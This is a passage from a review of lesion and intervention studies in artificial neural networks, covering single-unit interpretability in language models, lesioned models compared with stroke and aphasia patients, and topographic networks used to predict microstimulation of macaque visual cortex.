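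Ranadive and colleagues suggest that selective units in the early layers provide a crude shortcut at the start of training, when all the layers still represent images in similar ways, and that the selective units found in trained networks are left over from this period. The timing of the effect supports the idea, but the mechanism is unknown. Strengthening selectivity at the start didn't help either, and both changes biased the network's early predictions too heavily towards some classes. Part of the harm might therefore come from disturbing the first epoch of training, whether selectivity is raised or lowered.

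### Single units in language models

A related dispute about language models peaked in late 2026. These models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and researchers often call their hidden units neurons. The standard view was that most of these units are hard to interpret. Anthropic (2023) described many units as polysemantic, meaning they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. Its example from vision is a unit in the network InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

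The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than units has to represent several concepts with the same units. Many researchers therefore stopped analysing units directly and instead trained a second network, often a sparse autoencoder, to describe the activity using a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this had been a mistake. The essay counts each unit's positive and negative activity separately. It estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of these halves have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. The essay describes the audits behind these estimates as preliminary, and the figures depend on how much weak activity is included and what counts as a single job.

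Cammarata also reinterprets a well-known example of superposition in InceptionV1, where a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog units. Cammarata and Chris Olah found the example in 2019 and thought the network was storing car information in the dog units for later units to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later unit uses that combination of dog units. If so, the dog units resemble unit C in the toy network, because a researcher could find information about cars in them that the network doesn't use.

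Two studies in November 2026 combined this kind of observation with interventions. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, examined a Qwen model with a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only some of its groups of units. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what units add to a model's output as well as what activates them. The main findings rest on different kinds of evidence:

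| Finding | What the researchers did | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| About 90 per cent of halves have one main job (Cammarata) | Judged what the units respond to | Observation |
| A written description predicts whether a unit will be active in a passage, with 95 per cent accuracy (Tigges and colleagues) | Compared predictions with recorded activity | Observation |
| The model's error rises by only 2.9 per cent without the weakest 92.2 per cent of activity (Tigges and colleagues) | Silenced weakly active units | Intervention |
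| Simulated activity repairs 73 per cent of the repairable damage from removing a unit (Tigges and colleagues) | Replaced a unit's activity with predictions from its description | Intervention |
| Units contribute two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of cases or fewer (Shone and Dunlap) | Interpreted what units add to the output | Mainly observation |
| It usually takes changes to many units to make a model get a fact wrong (Shone and Dunlap) | Changed the units' activity | Intervention |

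The 95 per cent accuracy shows that the descriptions predict when units are active, but not that this activity matters. For example, "responds to cats" would perfectly predict the activity of unit C in the toy network. The simulation test is more demanding because removing a unit must first do some damage, and the test then measures how much of that damage a description can undo. The descriptions worked best when a unit was strongly active, which is also when Tigges and colleagues found that units have most of their influence. They acknowledge that some units have several unrelated roles.

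Silencing the weakest activity shows that the model needs relatively few units at any one moment. It doesn't show that those units are easy to understand. It also doesn't show that the others could be removed permanently, because a unit that is weak for one token may be essential for the next.

The absolute number of units involved can also be large. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit of a 2.9 per cent rise in error to 23 open models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of units needed for each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Tigges and colleagues had also left untouched one group of units that is always active. When inneratom-ai counted that group, the share of active units the model kept was about 18 per cent, not 7.8 per cent.

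The same study found that some of the apparent selectivity in mixture-of-experts models comes from how they sort tokens. A unit that receives only certain tokens can look selective because it never processes the others. In two such models, when a standard clustering method sorted the tokens instead, the units looked almost as selective. The study did not test this in the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where sorting depends less on the token itself.

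The 1 per cent figure from Shone and Dunlap covers only what a unit contributes at any one time. In the language model Llama 3.1, they found a unit that promotes the word "John" in text on two unrelated topics, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description based on what activates the unit did not mention "John". A unit can therefore look polysemantic from its inputs but have a simple effect on the output.

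In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used individual units to detect harmful text and to steer models. As detectors, the units generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering, which adds a unit's output to the model's activity, changed behaviour about as well as trained methods did. This shows that a unit's output can influence the model, but not whether the model normally relies on that unit for the behaviour, which removing the unit would test.

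Other evidence is mixed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a language model's activity can be described as sparsely with single units as with the features of sparse autoencoders, and used the units to trace the causal steps behind the model's outputs. But *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, a study of AlexNet, found that explanations based on single units were less complete and harder to understand than those based on principal components, the mixtures of units along which activity varies most. Units may be a better basis for explanation in some networks than in others.

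Removing units one at a time may reveal little about an ability that depends on many units, even when single units are understandable. Shone and Dunlap found that the units involved in recalling a fact generally represented related concepts, but the model usually still got the fact right until they changed many of those units together.

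## Lesioning groups of units and comparing the deficits with brain damage

Experimenters who remove many units at once must choose which ones, because there are far too many possible groups to try them all. Researchers who compare networks with brains usually borrow a method from neuroscience called the functional localizer. To find the regions of a person's brain that respond to faces, neuroscientists show the person faces and other images in a scanner and mark the voxels that respond more to the faces. The same images can identify face-selective units in a network.

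Experimenters lesion a group of units the same way they lesion a single unit, and they lesion random groups of the same size as a control. They can then compare the deficits with those of people or animals with brain damage, but few studies complete every step.

### Face, body, scene and word units

Prince and colleagues applied this design to a version of AlexNet trained without labels. Their training method makes two distorted copies of each photograph and adjusts the weights until both copies produce nearly the same output, while keeping the output units as independent of one another as possible. The network is never given categories, so any selectivity for faces has to come from the photographs.

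The localizer contained 288 pictures each of faces, bodies, scenes, written characters and objects, along with some scrambled images. A unit counted as face-selective only if it responded reliably more to faces than to every other kind of picture. In one late layer, 35.7 per cent of units were selective for faces, bodies, scenes or words, compared with 14.6 per cent in an untrained network. The untrained units' preferences did not carry over to a second set of pictures.

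A network trained without labels does not output category names, so the team trained a linear classifier to predict ImageNet's 1,000 categories from the last hidden layer. The correct category was among the top five predictions 61.5 per cent of the time. The team then silenced all the face-selective units in seven layers and measured the change in accuracy for each category. They did the same for the other three groups of units.

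Each lesion therefore produced a list of 1,000 deficits. The lists for different lesions were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.02. Noise could also produce a correlation near zero, since there were only 50 test images per category, so the team used half of the images to find the ten categories that each lesion hurt most and the other half to measure the deficits. Silencing the face units lowered accuracy on their ten categories by 53.2 percentage points, while silencing the scene units raised it by 2.4 points.

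Lesioning random groups of the same size did not harm some categories much more than others. After lesions to the selective groups, accuracy tended to fall more for categories that had activated the group more strongly in the intact network. The average correlation between activity and the change in accuracy was −0.57 for selective groups and close to zero for random groups.

The choice of test is the weakest step. ImageNet has no category for faces or written words, so the experiment didn't measure whether the network had lost the ability to recognise either. Silencing the face units mainly hurt recognition of dog breeds and of objects that often appear with people, such as seat belts and cradles. Silencing the word units hurt recognition of insects, padlocks, wallets and dust jackets. Prince and colleagues mention evidence that a word-selective region of the human brain responds more to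 insects than to chairs or cars, but they also suggest that ImageNet may contain too little text. Having the network identify individual people before and after the lesion would be a closer parallel with a patient who cannot recognise faces.

The comparison with the brain was also indirect. The lesioned units had predicted the responses of the matching regions in healthy people, using sparse, positive weights. Not all face-related features predicted these responses equally well. A network trained only to identify faces predicted one face region with a correlation of 0.32, compared with 0.58 for the face units of the general network. The lesions show that the network relies on these units to recognise certain images, and the fit shows that the units respond somewhat like the brain region. Prince and colleagues leave open whether damage to that region would cause the same deficits.

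### Category-specific deficits in patients

The neurological evidence for separate face and word systems comes largely from single patients. Some people with prosopagnosia cannot recognise faces but can still read, while some with pure alexia cannot read but can still recognise faces. Researchers usually choose such patients for their unusual symptoms, so the cases don't show how often similar damage causes a broader deficit or none.

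Rice, Kerry and colleagues (2021), in *Category-selective deficits are the exception and not the rule*, instead recruited 64 patients by the location of their damage. Each had had a single stroke in the territory of the posterior cerebral artery, which includes much of the ventral stream. The team gave them comparable tests of word, object and face recognition and compared their scores with those of 46 healthy people, adjusting for age.

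| Deficits | Number of patients |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Words, objects and faces | 22 |
| Two of the three | 15 |
| Words only | 6 |
| Faces only | 0 |
| Objects only | 0 |

Patients with all three deficits typically had larger lesions. The six patients with a deficit only for words included some with left-hemisphere damage and some with right-hemisphere damage, although the textbook account places reading in the left hemisphere. Rice and colleagues conclude that both hemispheres support visual recognition and that recognizing words, objects and faces relies on much of the same system.

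The network's clean separation therefore resembles the rare patient more than the typical one. The typical patient doesn't contradict the network result, because the two lesions are very different. A stroke destroys whatever tissue an artery supplies, usually in one hemisphere. Prince and colleagues removed face units throughout the network and spared all the units among them. An experimenter could imitate a typical stroke by removing one continuous patch from a topographic network, in which neighbouring units respond similarly.

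Sixty of the 64 patients had lost part of their visual field, and across the group, more severe loss on the right went with worse reading. Some of the word deficits might therefore come partly from words falling in the blind area.

### What a random lesion rules out

Lesioning random units is most informative when it barely affects performance. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, took a network trained on ImageNet and looked for units that responded most to pleasant, neutral or unpleasant photographs. They kept only units with the same preference in two separate picture collections, then trained a small output layer to recognise each emotion. They scored the network with F1, which combines the share of unpleasant pictures labelled correctly with the share of "unpleasant" labels that are correct.

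In the layer with the largest effect, silencing the units that preferred unpleasant pictures lowered this score from 0.62 to 0.13 for one collection and from 0.67 to 0.41 for the other. Silencing the same number of random units changed almost nothing, so the deficit depended on which units the team silenced.

The random lesion doesn't show what kind of deficit this was. If a third of the pictures were unpleasant, guessing by coin toss would score 0.4. A score of 0.13 suggests that the network had mostly stopped answering "unpleasant", perhaps because the lesion shifted its output towards the other answer. The remaining units might still distinguish the pictures, and retraining the output layer after the lesion would test this.

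Larger lesions can also make a group of units look more important than it is. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) describes lesions of units that language models use for grammatical agreement, such as matching a verb to its subject. Silencing the top 0.5 per cent of units reduced performance on a grammar test by 5.34 per cent on average, compared with 0.97 per cent for random units. Silencing the top 5 per cent reduced it by 15.17 per cent, but silencing the same number of random units reduced it by 12.72 per cent. Most of the damage from the larger lesion therefore had little to do with which units were silenced.

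In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) added another control. In 16 models, they used localizers to find units for mathematics and for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe. They then silenced the units that responded most to each localizer, the units that responded least, and random units. Silencing the least responsive units sometimes impaired performance more than silencing the most responsive ones. Silencing the mathematics units also often impaired theory of mind more than silencing the theory-of-mind units did. A localizer can therefore identify units that respond to a task without identifying the ones needed to perform it.

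Lesioning a chosen group of units can do more harm than random lesions even if the group does not serve the function being studied. AlKhamissi and colleagues had earlier localised a "language network" of units in language models and found that silencing it impaired the models. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) points out that the lesion may have impaired the models by removing outlier units, whose activity is unusual and whose loss can disrupt a model for reasons unrelated to language. A small random group would rarely include many outliers, so it would do less harm whether or not the localised units were involved in language. A better control would be a group with similarly extreme activity but no preference for language. The experimenter should also test other abilities, since a language network should matter less for those.

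### Predicting listeners' brains from a damaged model

Researchers can also lesion a model to test which of its parts it needs to match brain activity. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) used fMRI recordings from 112 people who had listened to *The Little Prince* for about 100 minutes in their native language (English, Chinese or French). They predicted the activity of each voxel from the final layer of each of six language models, before and after lesioning the models.

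They removed individual weights instead of units. To find out which weights mattered for a language, they trained each model further on novels in that language and computed

importance = |weight| × Σ |gradient|

The gradient is the rate at which the model's error would change with the weight, and the sum runs over the training steps. A weight is important if it is large and the error is repeatedly sensitive to it. The team added the scores for the three languages to find the weights important to all of them, which they called the core. They then set the top 1 per cent of core weights to zero in every layer.

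This damage reduced the correlation between predicted and measured brain activity by 60.32 per cent on average. The damaged layer contained less information that a weighted sum could use. The team fitted new regressions to the damaged models, so the loss isn't simply due to applying old regression weights to altered activity.

But the lesion also destroyed the models' ability to process language. In one of the Qwen models, perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, rose from 6.75 to almost 3.8 million. The original score is roughly equivalent to choosing among seven equally likely tokens. Giving every token in the model's vocabulary the same probability would produce a perplexity of about 150,000. The damaged model did far worse because it confidently predicted the wrong tokens.

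We can learn little from a lesion this destructive about what the missing weights contributed to the match with the brain. Nearly anything measured from the final layer would probably get worse, including predictions of brain activity. The team found that probes read sentence structure from the model less accurately after the lesion, and that the activity for the three languages, previously separate, had partly merged. The remaining correlation, about 40 per cent of the original on average, is also hard to interpret. It may have survived because some of the original score came from simple properties of the speech, such as how quickly the words arrive.

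Cui and colleagues acknowledge this problem and give two reasons to think that the lesion did more than ruin the models. One is that prediction accuracy fell mainly in brain regions that process language. This is weak evidence, because the intact models predicted those regions best, so any kind of damage could have lowered accuracy most there.

Their other reason is the comparison with random lesions, which the paper presents only as a graph. Random lesions test whether it matters which weights are removed, but they can separate the loss of brain-related information from the loss of language only if they damage the model's language as badly as the core lesions do. Cui and colleagues therefore suggest varying the size of the lesions and comparing ones that impair language equally. For example, a small core lesion and a larger random one might both raise perplexity to 20. If the core lesion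 still reduced brain prediction more, general damage to the model's language could not explain the difference.

The language-specific lesions are more informative because the models still worked afterwards. To find the weights specific to French, the team ranked the weights by their importance for each language. Each weight's score was its percentile for French minus the higher of its percentiles for English and Chinese. A weight at the 95th percentile for French, the 60th for English and the 50th for Chinese would score 35. The team again set the top-scoring 1 per cent to zero.

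In one of the Mistral models, each lesion reduced prediction most for native speakers of the matching language. The English and French lesions each also affected prediction for native speakers of the other language more than for native Chinese speakers. The three lesions removed similar numbers of weights by the same method, so each serves as a control for the others.

Cui and colleagues conclude that the brain, too, combines a shared system with smaller specialisations for particular languages. The lesions support this more strongly for the models than for the brain, because a model made worse at French should become worse at predicting the brain activity of people listening to French, even if their brains process every language in the same way.

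The outcome may also depend on how researchers measure a unit's importance. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports language-specific lesions in 17 models. Removing the units selected for Chinese hurt Chinese more than English in all 17, but removing the units selected for English hurt English reliably more than Chinese in only five. A different measure of importance changed which language showed a specific deficit and how clear that deficit was.

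### Errors like those of stroke patients

Another approach is to compare the errors that damaged networks and patients make. In 1991, Hinton and Shallice lesioned a small network and reproduced the reading errors of people with deep dyslexia, who may read a word as another with a related meaning. Researchers now compare lesioned large language models with people who have aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage.

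In *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) gave patients and a damaged model the same two clinical tests, naming pictures and completing sentences. Someone shown a picture of a sheep might make a semantic error ("goat"), make a phonemic error ("sheeb") or give no answer. The proportions of these errors form an error profile. Of the 410 people with aphasia in the database, only 214 had the data needed for the naming analysis and 184 for sentence completion.

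The team first fitted regressions that predict the damage in 24 regions of the left hemisphere from a patient's error profile. On patients left out of the fitting, the naming regressions explained at most 26 per cent of the variance in any region. The team then damaged LLaVA, a model that accepts images and text, by changing some of the weights in one layer at a time:

new weight = old weight × (1 + *ε*)

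Here *ε* is random noise. Varying the layer, the share of the layer affected and the amount of noise gave 1,987 usable error profiles for naming.

The regressions predicted a brain lesion from each of these profiles. The team compared this prediction with the average lesion of the five patients whose errors were most similar to the model's, and with the lesions of five patients chosen at random. The prediction matched the similar patients better in 67.1 per cent of cases (chance would be about 50), but the average improvement in correlation was only 0.013. For sentence completion, the figures were 68.3 per cent and 0.071.

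This result is weaker evidence about the model than it might seem, because the comparison uses only the model's errors and nothing from its layers. If someone invented an error profile with many semantic errors, the regressions would predict the damage typical of patients who make such errors, and the five most similar patients would be people of that kind. The match would probably be better than chance even with no model involved. Fridriksson and colleagues maintain that the method doesn't guarantee agreement and that arbitrary errors would have failed the test. Running invented profiles through the same procedure would settle this, but their random baseline changes only the patients.

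They are more cautious about another finding, that the model's semantic errors pointed to damage in the brain's ventral language pathway and its phonemic errors to the dorsal one. They acknowledge that the regressions may have carried this division over from the patients. They also warn that the same error can have different causes in patients and in the model. A patient may know what a picture shows but be unable to retrieve the word, while a heavily damaged model may fail to produce any output.

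Several of the researchers have a financial interest in the method. Fridriksson and a co-author, Jeff Charney, own stakes in two companies, NXTLLM and ALLT.AI, that hold related patents. Fridriksson and Newman-Norlund are also named as inventors on another patent application. Replication by an unconnected group would therefore be especially valuable.

In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) started from the patients instead, searching for a damaged version of LLaVA with the same error profile as each of 278 patients. The team overlaps with that of the earlier study and again includes people affiliated with ALLT.AI. The researchers tried 4,000 combinations of layer, extent and noise, each with 50 random draws. For 79.5 per cent of the patients, at least one combination matched all seven types of response, within limits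 based on how much people's scores vary when they repeat the test.

A search that large has many chances to find a match. Yang and colleagues showed that chance matches on each type of response separately could not explain their success, but they did not test whether a matched model predicts anything new about its patient, such as the patient's score on a different language test.

In a control experiment, damaging only the units that a localizer identified as most involved in naming made the models match patients no better than damaging units from anywhere in the layer. The errors apparently depended more on the amount of damage and the layer than on which units were damaged. The noise used to damage the units is therefore a poor analogue of a stroke, whose effects depend heavily on its location in the brain.

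Other researchers search for lesions that cause a particular syndrome. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for sets of attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, whose removal leads a trained classifier to label a model's output as aphasic. The search succeeded in 54 of 66 combinations of model, task and type of aphasia, and in the other 12 the output was scrambled. Human experts agreed with the classifier on 90 per cent of the lesioned models' answers. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) similarly reports patient-like profiles after damage to the 2 per cent of components most closely linked to a type of aphasia. These searches show that some lesions produce aphasia-like language, but they do not show that damage usually has this effect.

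Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, lesioned models without trying to produce a particular syndrome. In five models with about a billion parameters each, they set some or all of the weights to zero in one component of one layer at a time. They scored 112,426 outputs for symptoms of aphasia and compared them with 6,000 samples of speech from people with and without aphasia. All the symptoms they looked for appeared in the models, but their frequencies and combinations differed greatly from those in people. Some lesions produced output that resembled one type of aphasia more than another, which may explain why studies that compare only broad types find agreement between models and people.

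Another language model scored the symptoms, using a method that human experts had checked on 561 texts. The results also depend on model size. In a model with 7 billion parameters, lesions confined to one layer caused no detectable symptoms.

Similar errors are weak evidence of similar mechanisms, because they may arise from patients and models facing the same task in the same language. In both, "sheep" is closer to "goat" than to "hammer", so moderate damage could easily lead to naming the wrong animal. Differences can be more informative. LLaVA made far fewer phonemic errors than patients, probably because it produces tokens rather than assembling words from individual sounds. Roll and colleagues infer from the mismatches that human aphasias reflect the brain's particular organisation, and that damage to a language system does not necessarily produce them.

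### A fitted model that helped to interpret a brain lesion

Researchers can also use an intact network to predict the effects of a brain lesion. Perirhinal cortex lies next to IT and is important for memory. Researchers disagree about whether it also contributes to perception, because lesion experiments have given conflicting results.

The review *Evolving perspectives of medial temporal memory function* describes monkeys with perirhinal damage that had trouble picking the odd one out when they had to recognise an object from different angles, but not when the odd one differed in colour or size. Studies of people with damage in this area have also found perceptual deficits.

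Eldridge, Matsumoto and colleagues (2018) found the opposite in *Perceptual processing in the ventral visual stream requires area TE*. Their monkeys classified images that blended a cat and a dog in different proportions. Removing TE, the front part of IT, badly impaired the animals when they first saw a new set of images. Removing rhinal cortex, which includes perirhinal cortex, caused no deficit, so the researchers concluded that perception does not require rhinal cortex.

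*Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved*, which Eldridge co-authored, reanalyses this experiment with a goal-driven model. The researchers took a layer of an object-recognition network that predicts IT recordings well, and trained a weighted sum of its units to tell the cats from the dogs. The network has nothing that corresponds to perirhinal cortex, so its performance estimates what an animal could do with IT alone.

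For each blend of cat and dog, the model predicted how often the monkeys would answer "dog". It explained 98 per cent of the variance in the answers of three intact monkeys and 99 per cent for three with lesions. IT alone should therefore be enough for this task, so removing perirhinal cortex should have no effect on performance, even if that region contributes to perception.

The human results came from a harder task. People saw two images of the same object from different angles and one of another object, and had to pick the odd one out. Healthy people did better than both the network and a weighted sum of recordings from macaque IT, while people with perirhinal damage did about as well as the network. The human and monkey results are compatible because perirhinal damage impairs performance where IT is not sufficient, and Eldridge and colleagues had used images for which IT was sufficient.

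Neighbouring blends look almost identical, so pixel similarity alone might have explained the network's agreement with the monkeys. A classifier that used only the pixels explained 94 per cent of the variance when similar blends appeared in both the training and test images. The researchers therefore trained on some cat-dog pairs and tested on others. The pixel classifier then explained only 5 per cent, while the network still explained 87 per cent for monkeys with lesions and 88 per cent for intact ones.

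The model did less well on individual images. The monkeys agreed with one another about which images looked more like a dog, and the model matched them less closely than they matched each other. The model is good enough to estimate whether IT can support a task overall, but not to reproduce each of an animal's choices.

The reanalysis also doesn't prove that perirhinal cortex is necessary for perception. Healthy people might outperform the network because of another area, such as prefrontal cortex. A stronger experiment would use images on which intact monkeys clearly outperform the network, then test whether removing only perirhinal cortex eliminates their advantage.

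## Using a fitted model to predict interventions on a real brain

The perirhinal reanalysis used a network to reinterpret a completed lesion experiment. A harder test for a model is to predict what will happen when someone changes the activity of a working brain. Experimenters can change it indirectly, by choosing what the animal sees, or directly, with an electric current, light or a drug.

### Driving neurons with computed images

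A model fitted to a neuron predicts its response to any image, so researchers can search for the image that should drive the neuron most. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2018), in *Neural Population Control via Deep ANN Image Synthesis*, did this for V4 in two macaques. They fitted weighted sums of units from AlexNet's third convolutional layer to 75 recording sites, using responses to 640 images of objects on unrelated backgrounds. To make an image for a site, they started from random pixels. At each step, they used backpropagation to compute how the site's predicted response would change with each pixel, then adjusted every pixel slightly in the direction that raised the prediction. After 700 steps, they showed the image to the monkey.

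At 41 of the 62 sites with reliable recordings, at least one of five computed images produced a stronger response than any of the original 640. The team also tried to activate one site while holding all the others at baseline, which is harder because nearby neurons often respond to the same features. The other sites became quieter, but only 19 sites exceeded their natural maximum when targeted.

The full study appeared in 2019. According to MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test*, the computed images on average raised activity about 40 per cent above the level for natural images. The model predicted responses to the computed images with about 54 per cent accuracy, compared with nearly 90 per cent for natural ones.

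The computed images contain abstract patterns and no recognisable objects, so the model captured something about V4 that holds beyond the images used to fit it. A model that relied on the wrong feature, such as a cat's fur instead of its shape, would probably have failed, because the search can produce images with one feature and not the other. The drop in accuracy shows that the model still mispredicted much of V4's response to unfamiliar images.

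Ren and Bashivan (2024), in *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, compared how well 38 networks predicted V4 responses to natural and computed images, using recordings from three macaques. With ResNet-50, the correlation between predicted and measured responses exceeded 0.6 at 85 per cent of sites for natural images, but at only 38 per cent for computed ones. Fitting the weights to computed images improved predictions for those images, but the same weights then predicted responses to natural ones very poorly. A weighted sum of the layer's units could therefore describe V4's responses to either kind of image, but each kind needed different weights. Networks that performed better on object recognition tests with unusual pictures did not predict responses to computed images any better.

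The review *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* presents experiments of this kind as a step from correlation towards causal evidence. The experiments show that an image causes a response, but they can't isolate the effects of that response, because the image reaches V4 through the retina, V1 and V2 and changes the activity of many unrecorded neurons. If the monkey then behaved differently, the target neuron might not have contributed to the change.

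Computed images also cannot distinguish the layers *M* and *MQ*, which divide the same features differently among their units, because the search would produce the same images from both. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change the activity of particular units and compare the effect with that of the same change in a brain.

### Giving a network a spatial layout

An electrode's current affects the neurons near its tip. Neighbouring neurons in IT tend to have similar preferences, so a current might activate a cluster of face-selective neurons. In a standard network, a unit's only location is the part of the image it responds to. The network doesn't specify how far apart the face units in a layer are, so it cannot predict which units a current would reach.

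Topographic networks add the missing layout. Lee and DiCarlo (2019), in *Topographic Deep Artificial Neural Networks (TDANNs) predict face selectivity topography*, trained networks with an extra rule that approximates the brain's need to keep its wiring short, and obtained maps of category selectivity like those in IT. Margalit, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *A Unifying Framework for Functional Organization*, extended the idea to the whole ventral stream. They gave each unit a fixed position on a simulated sheet of cortex, one sheet per layer, and trained the network to minimise

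total cost = task cost + Σₖ *α*ₖ SLₖ

The task cost came from the same kind of training without labels that SimCLR uses. SLₖ is the spatial cost of layer *k*, and *α*ₖ, which sets its importance, was 0.25 in every layer. For each pair of units *i* and *j* in a small neighbourhood of the sheet, let *r*ᵢⱼ be the correlation between their responses to a batch of images and *d*ᵢⱼ the distance between them. Then

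SLₖ = 1 − corr(*r*, *D*), where *D*ᵢⱼ = 1 / (*d*ᵢⱼ + 1)

The penalty is low when close pairs respond more alike than distant pairs. Suppose three pairs of units lie 1, 3 and 9 millimetres apart, so that *D* is 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1. If their responses correlate at 0.8, 0.3 and 0, those values correlate perfectly with *D* and the penalty is 0. Swapping the values for the nearest and farthest pairs raises the penalty to 1.96, close to the maximum of 2. The units stay in place during training, and the penalty changes what they respond to by changing their weights.

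Convolution makes this harder, because a change to one unit's weights also changes its copies elsewhere on the sheet. Margalit and colleagues therefore chose the units' positions in advance. They took an ordinary trained network and swapped pairs of nearby units many thousands of times, undoing any swap that made neighbours respond less alike to striped patterns. They then froze the positions, reset all the weights to random values and retrained the network. The network in *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation* avoids the problem because its units don't share weights. Its training penalises differences between the weights of neighbouring units.

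After training, an early layer had a smooth map of preferred orientations much like the one in macaque V1. A late layer had patches of units selective for faces, bodies or places, similar in number and size to those in people. Margalit and colleagues chose the value of *α* by comparing the resulting maps with the brain's, so the match is only partly a prediction. Adding the spatial loss also reduced the accuracy of a classifier trained on the network's output, from 48.5 to 43.9 per cent of ImageNet photographs.

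### Simulating a current

With a layout in place, researchers can specify how a current changes each unit's activity. Schrimpf, McGrath and colleagues (2024), in *Topographic Deep ANN Models Predict the Perceptual Effects*, wrote such rules for electrical stimulation, for silencing with light and for silencing with muscimol. For stimulation, the change in activity at a distance *d* from the electrode is

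Δ*r*(*d*) = min(*r*_base + *γ* *f*_pulse, *r*_max) × exp(−*d* / *λ*(*I*))

Here *r*_base is the neurons' normal firing rate, set to 30 spikes per second, *f*_pulse is the number of current pulses per second, and *γ* converts pulses into extra spikes. The limit *r*_max, 200 spikes per second, prevents impossible rates. The distance *λ* grows with the current *I*, so a larger current affects neurons further away without raising the peak. If the rate at the electrode is at its limit and *λ* is 1 millimetre, the change is 200 spikes per second at the tip, 74 at 1 millimetre and 27 at 2 millimetres. If *λ* is 2 millimetres, the change at 2 millimetres is 74 spikes per second. As written, the formula adds 30 spikes per second even when there are no pulses, so it makes sense only while the current is on.

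Schrimpf and colleagues set the constants from earlier measurements of how stimulation and silencing affect neurons, without using behavioural data. They then simulated the experiments from four published studies of macaque IT. In those experiments, silencing small regions had impaired the monkeys' ability to tell male from female faces or to recognise objects, and stimulation had changed how they classified and identified faces. The topographic network reproduced all five main findings, while a network with its IT units in random positions reproduced one.

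The random layout probably failed because each patch mixes units with unrelated preferences, so stimulating or silencing a patch has no consistent effect. The comparison is good evidence that clustering matters, but weaker evidence for this particular network, since another model with similar clusters might also pass. The tests were also lenient, because a model only had to reproduce a study's central qualitative claim, whatever the size of the effect, and the results were already known. The agreement covers only the half of the visual field opposite the stimulated or silenced hemisphere.

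### Choosing where to stimulate

Existing visual prostheses can make people see simple shapes and letters by stimulating the early visual areas, where each electrode produces a spot of light at a predictable position. Evoking a whole object might require stimulating IT, which has no comparably simple map for placing electrodes. Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*, used topographic networks to choose the sites and then stimulated them in two macaques.

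The researchers first matched the network to each animal. Two to four days before each stimulation session, they used grids of electrodes in IT to record responses to 4,000 computer-generated images. They trained 43 topographic networks, which differed in their training photographs and random starting weights, and kept the pairs of network and grid for which a linear regression from the network best predicted the recorded responses. The best network explained 27 per cent of the variance on one grid in the first monkey and 19 per cent in the second. A network trained without the spatial loss did about as well in the first monkey, so the researchers could not have used the regression to tell whether the layout was right.

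To give each real electrode a single counterpart in the network, the team placed a simulated grid of 64 electrodes on the sheet of the network's deepest layer. They tried many positions and orientations and kept the placement with the highest average correlation between the responses at corresponding simulated and real electrodes.

For the behavioural task, an image generator produced rows of seven images. Along each row, the activity of one chosen site was meant to change steadily while the rest of the grid stayed constant. The monkey saw one image from the row for 200 milliseconds, then the two end images, and looked at whichever end image it judged more similar to the earlier one. On a random half of the trials, a 50-microamp current ran through the chosen electrode for 200 milliseconds. If the site contributes to the judgement, the current should push choices towards the end image that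 the site responds to more strongly.

The network performed the same task. It chose the end image whose activity pattern in the deepest layer was more similar to the pattern for the first image, with or without a simulated current. A network gives the same answer every time, so the team averaged over 30 rows per site to imitate an animal's variability. They plotted the share of choices for one end against the position in the row and measured how much the current changed the area under this curve. They then used the monkeys to test the combinations of site and images with the largest predicted shifts.

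In the second of two experiments, the team allowed electrodes to be 1.2 millimetres apart instead of 1.6 to make more sites available, but the implants were deteriorating and fewer sites were usable.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Monkeys | 2 | 1 |
| Sites tested in the first monkey | 13 | 9 |
| Correlation between predicted and observed shifts | 0.53 (*p* = 0.0012) | 0.09 (*p* = 0.8) |
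| Average shift reliably above zero | No (*p* > 0.05) | Yes (*p* = 0.043) |

The correlation of 0.09 comes from an earlier version of the paper by Mehrer and colleagues (2025). The later version reports only that the relationship was not significant.

In the first experiment, the network predicted which sites would have larger effects, with similar correlations between predicted and observed effects in the two monkeys (0.58 and 0.53). Its predictions accounted for about 28 per cent of the variation between sites. The plausible ranges for the correlations are wide, from 0.20 to 0.89 in one monkey and from 0.16 to 0.85 in the other. The network generally predicted larger shifts than the monkeys showed, and on average stimulation did not reliably move their choices in the intended direction.

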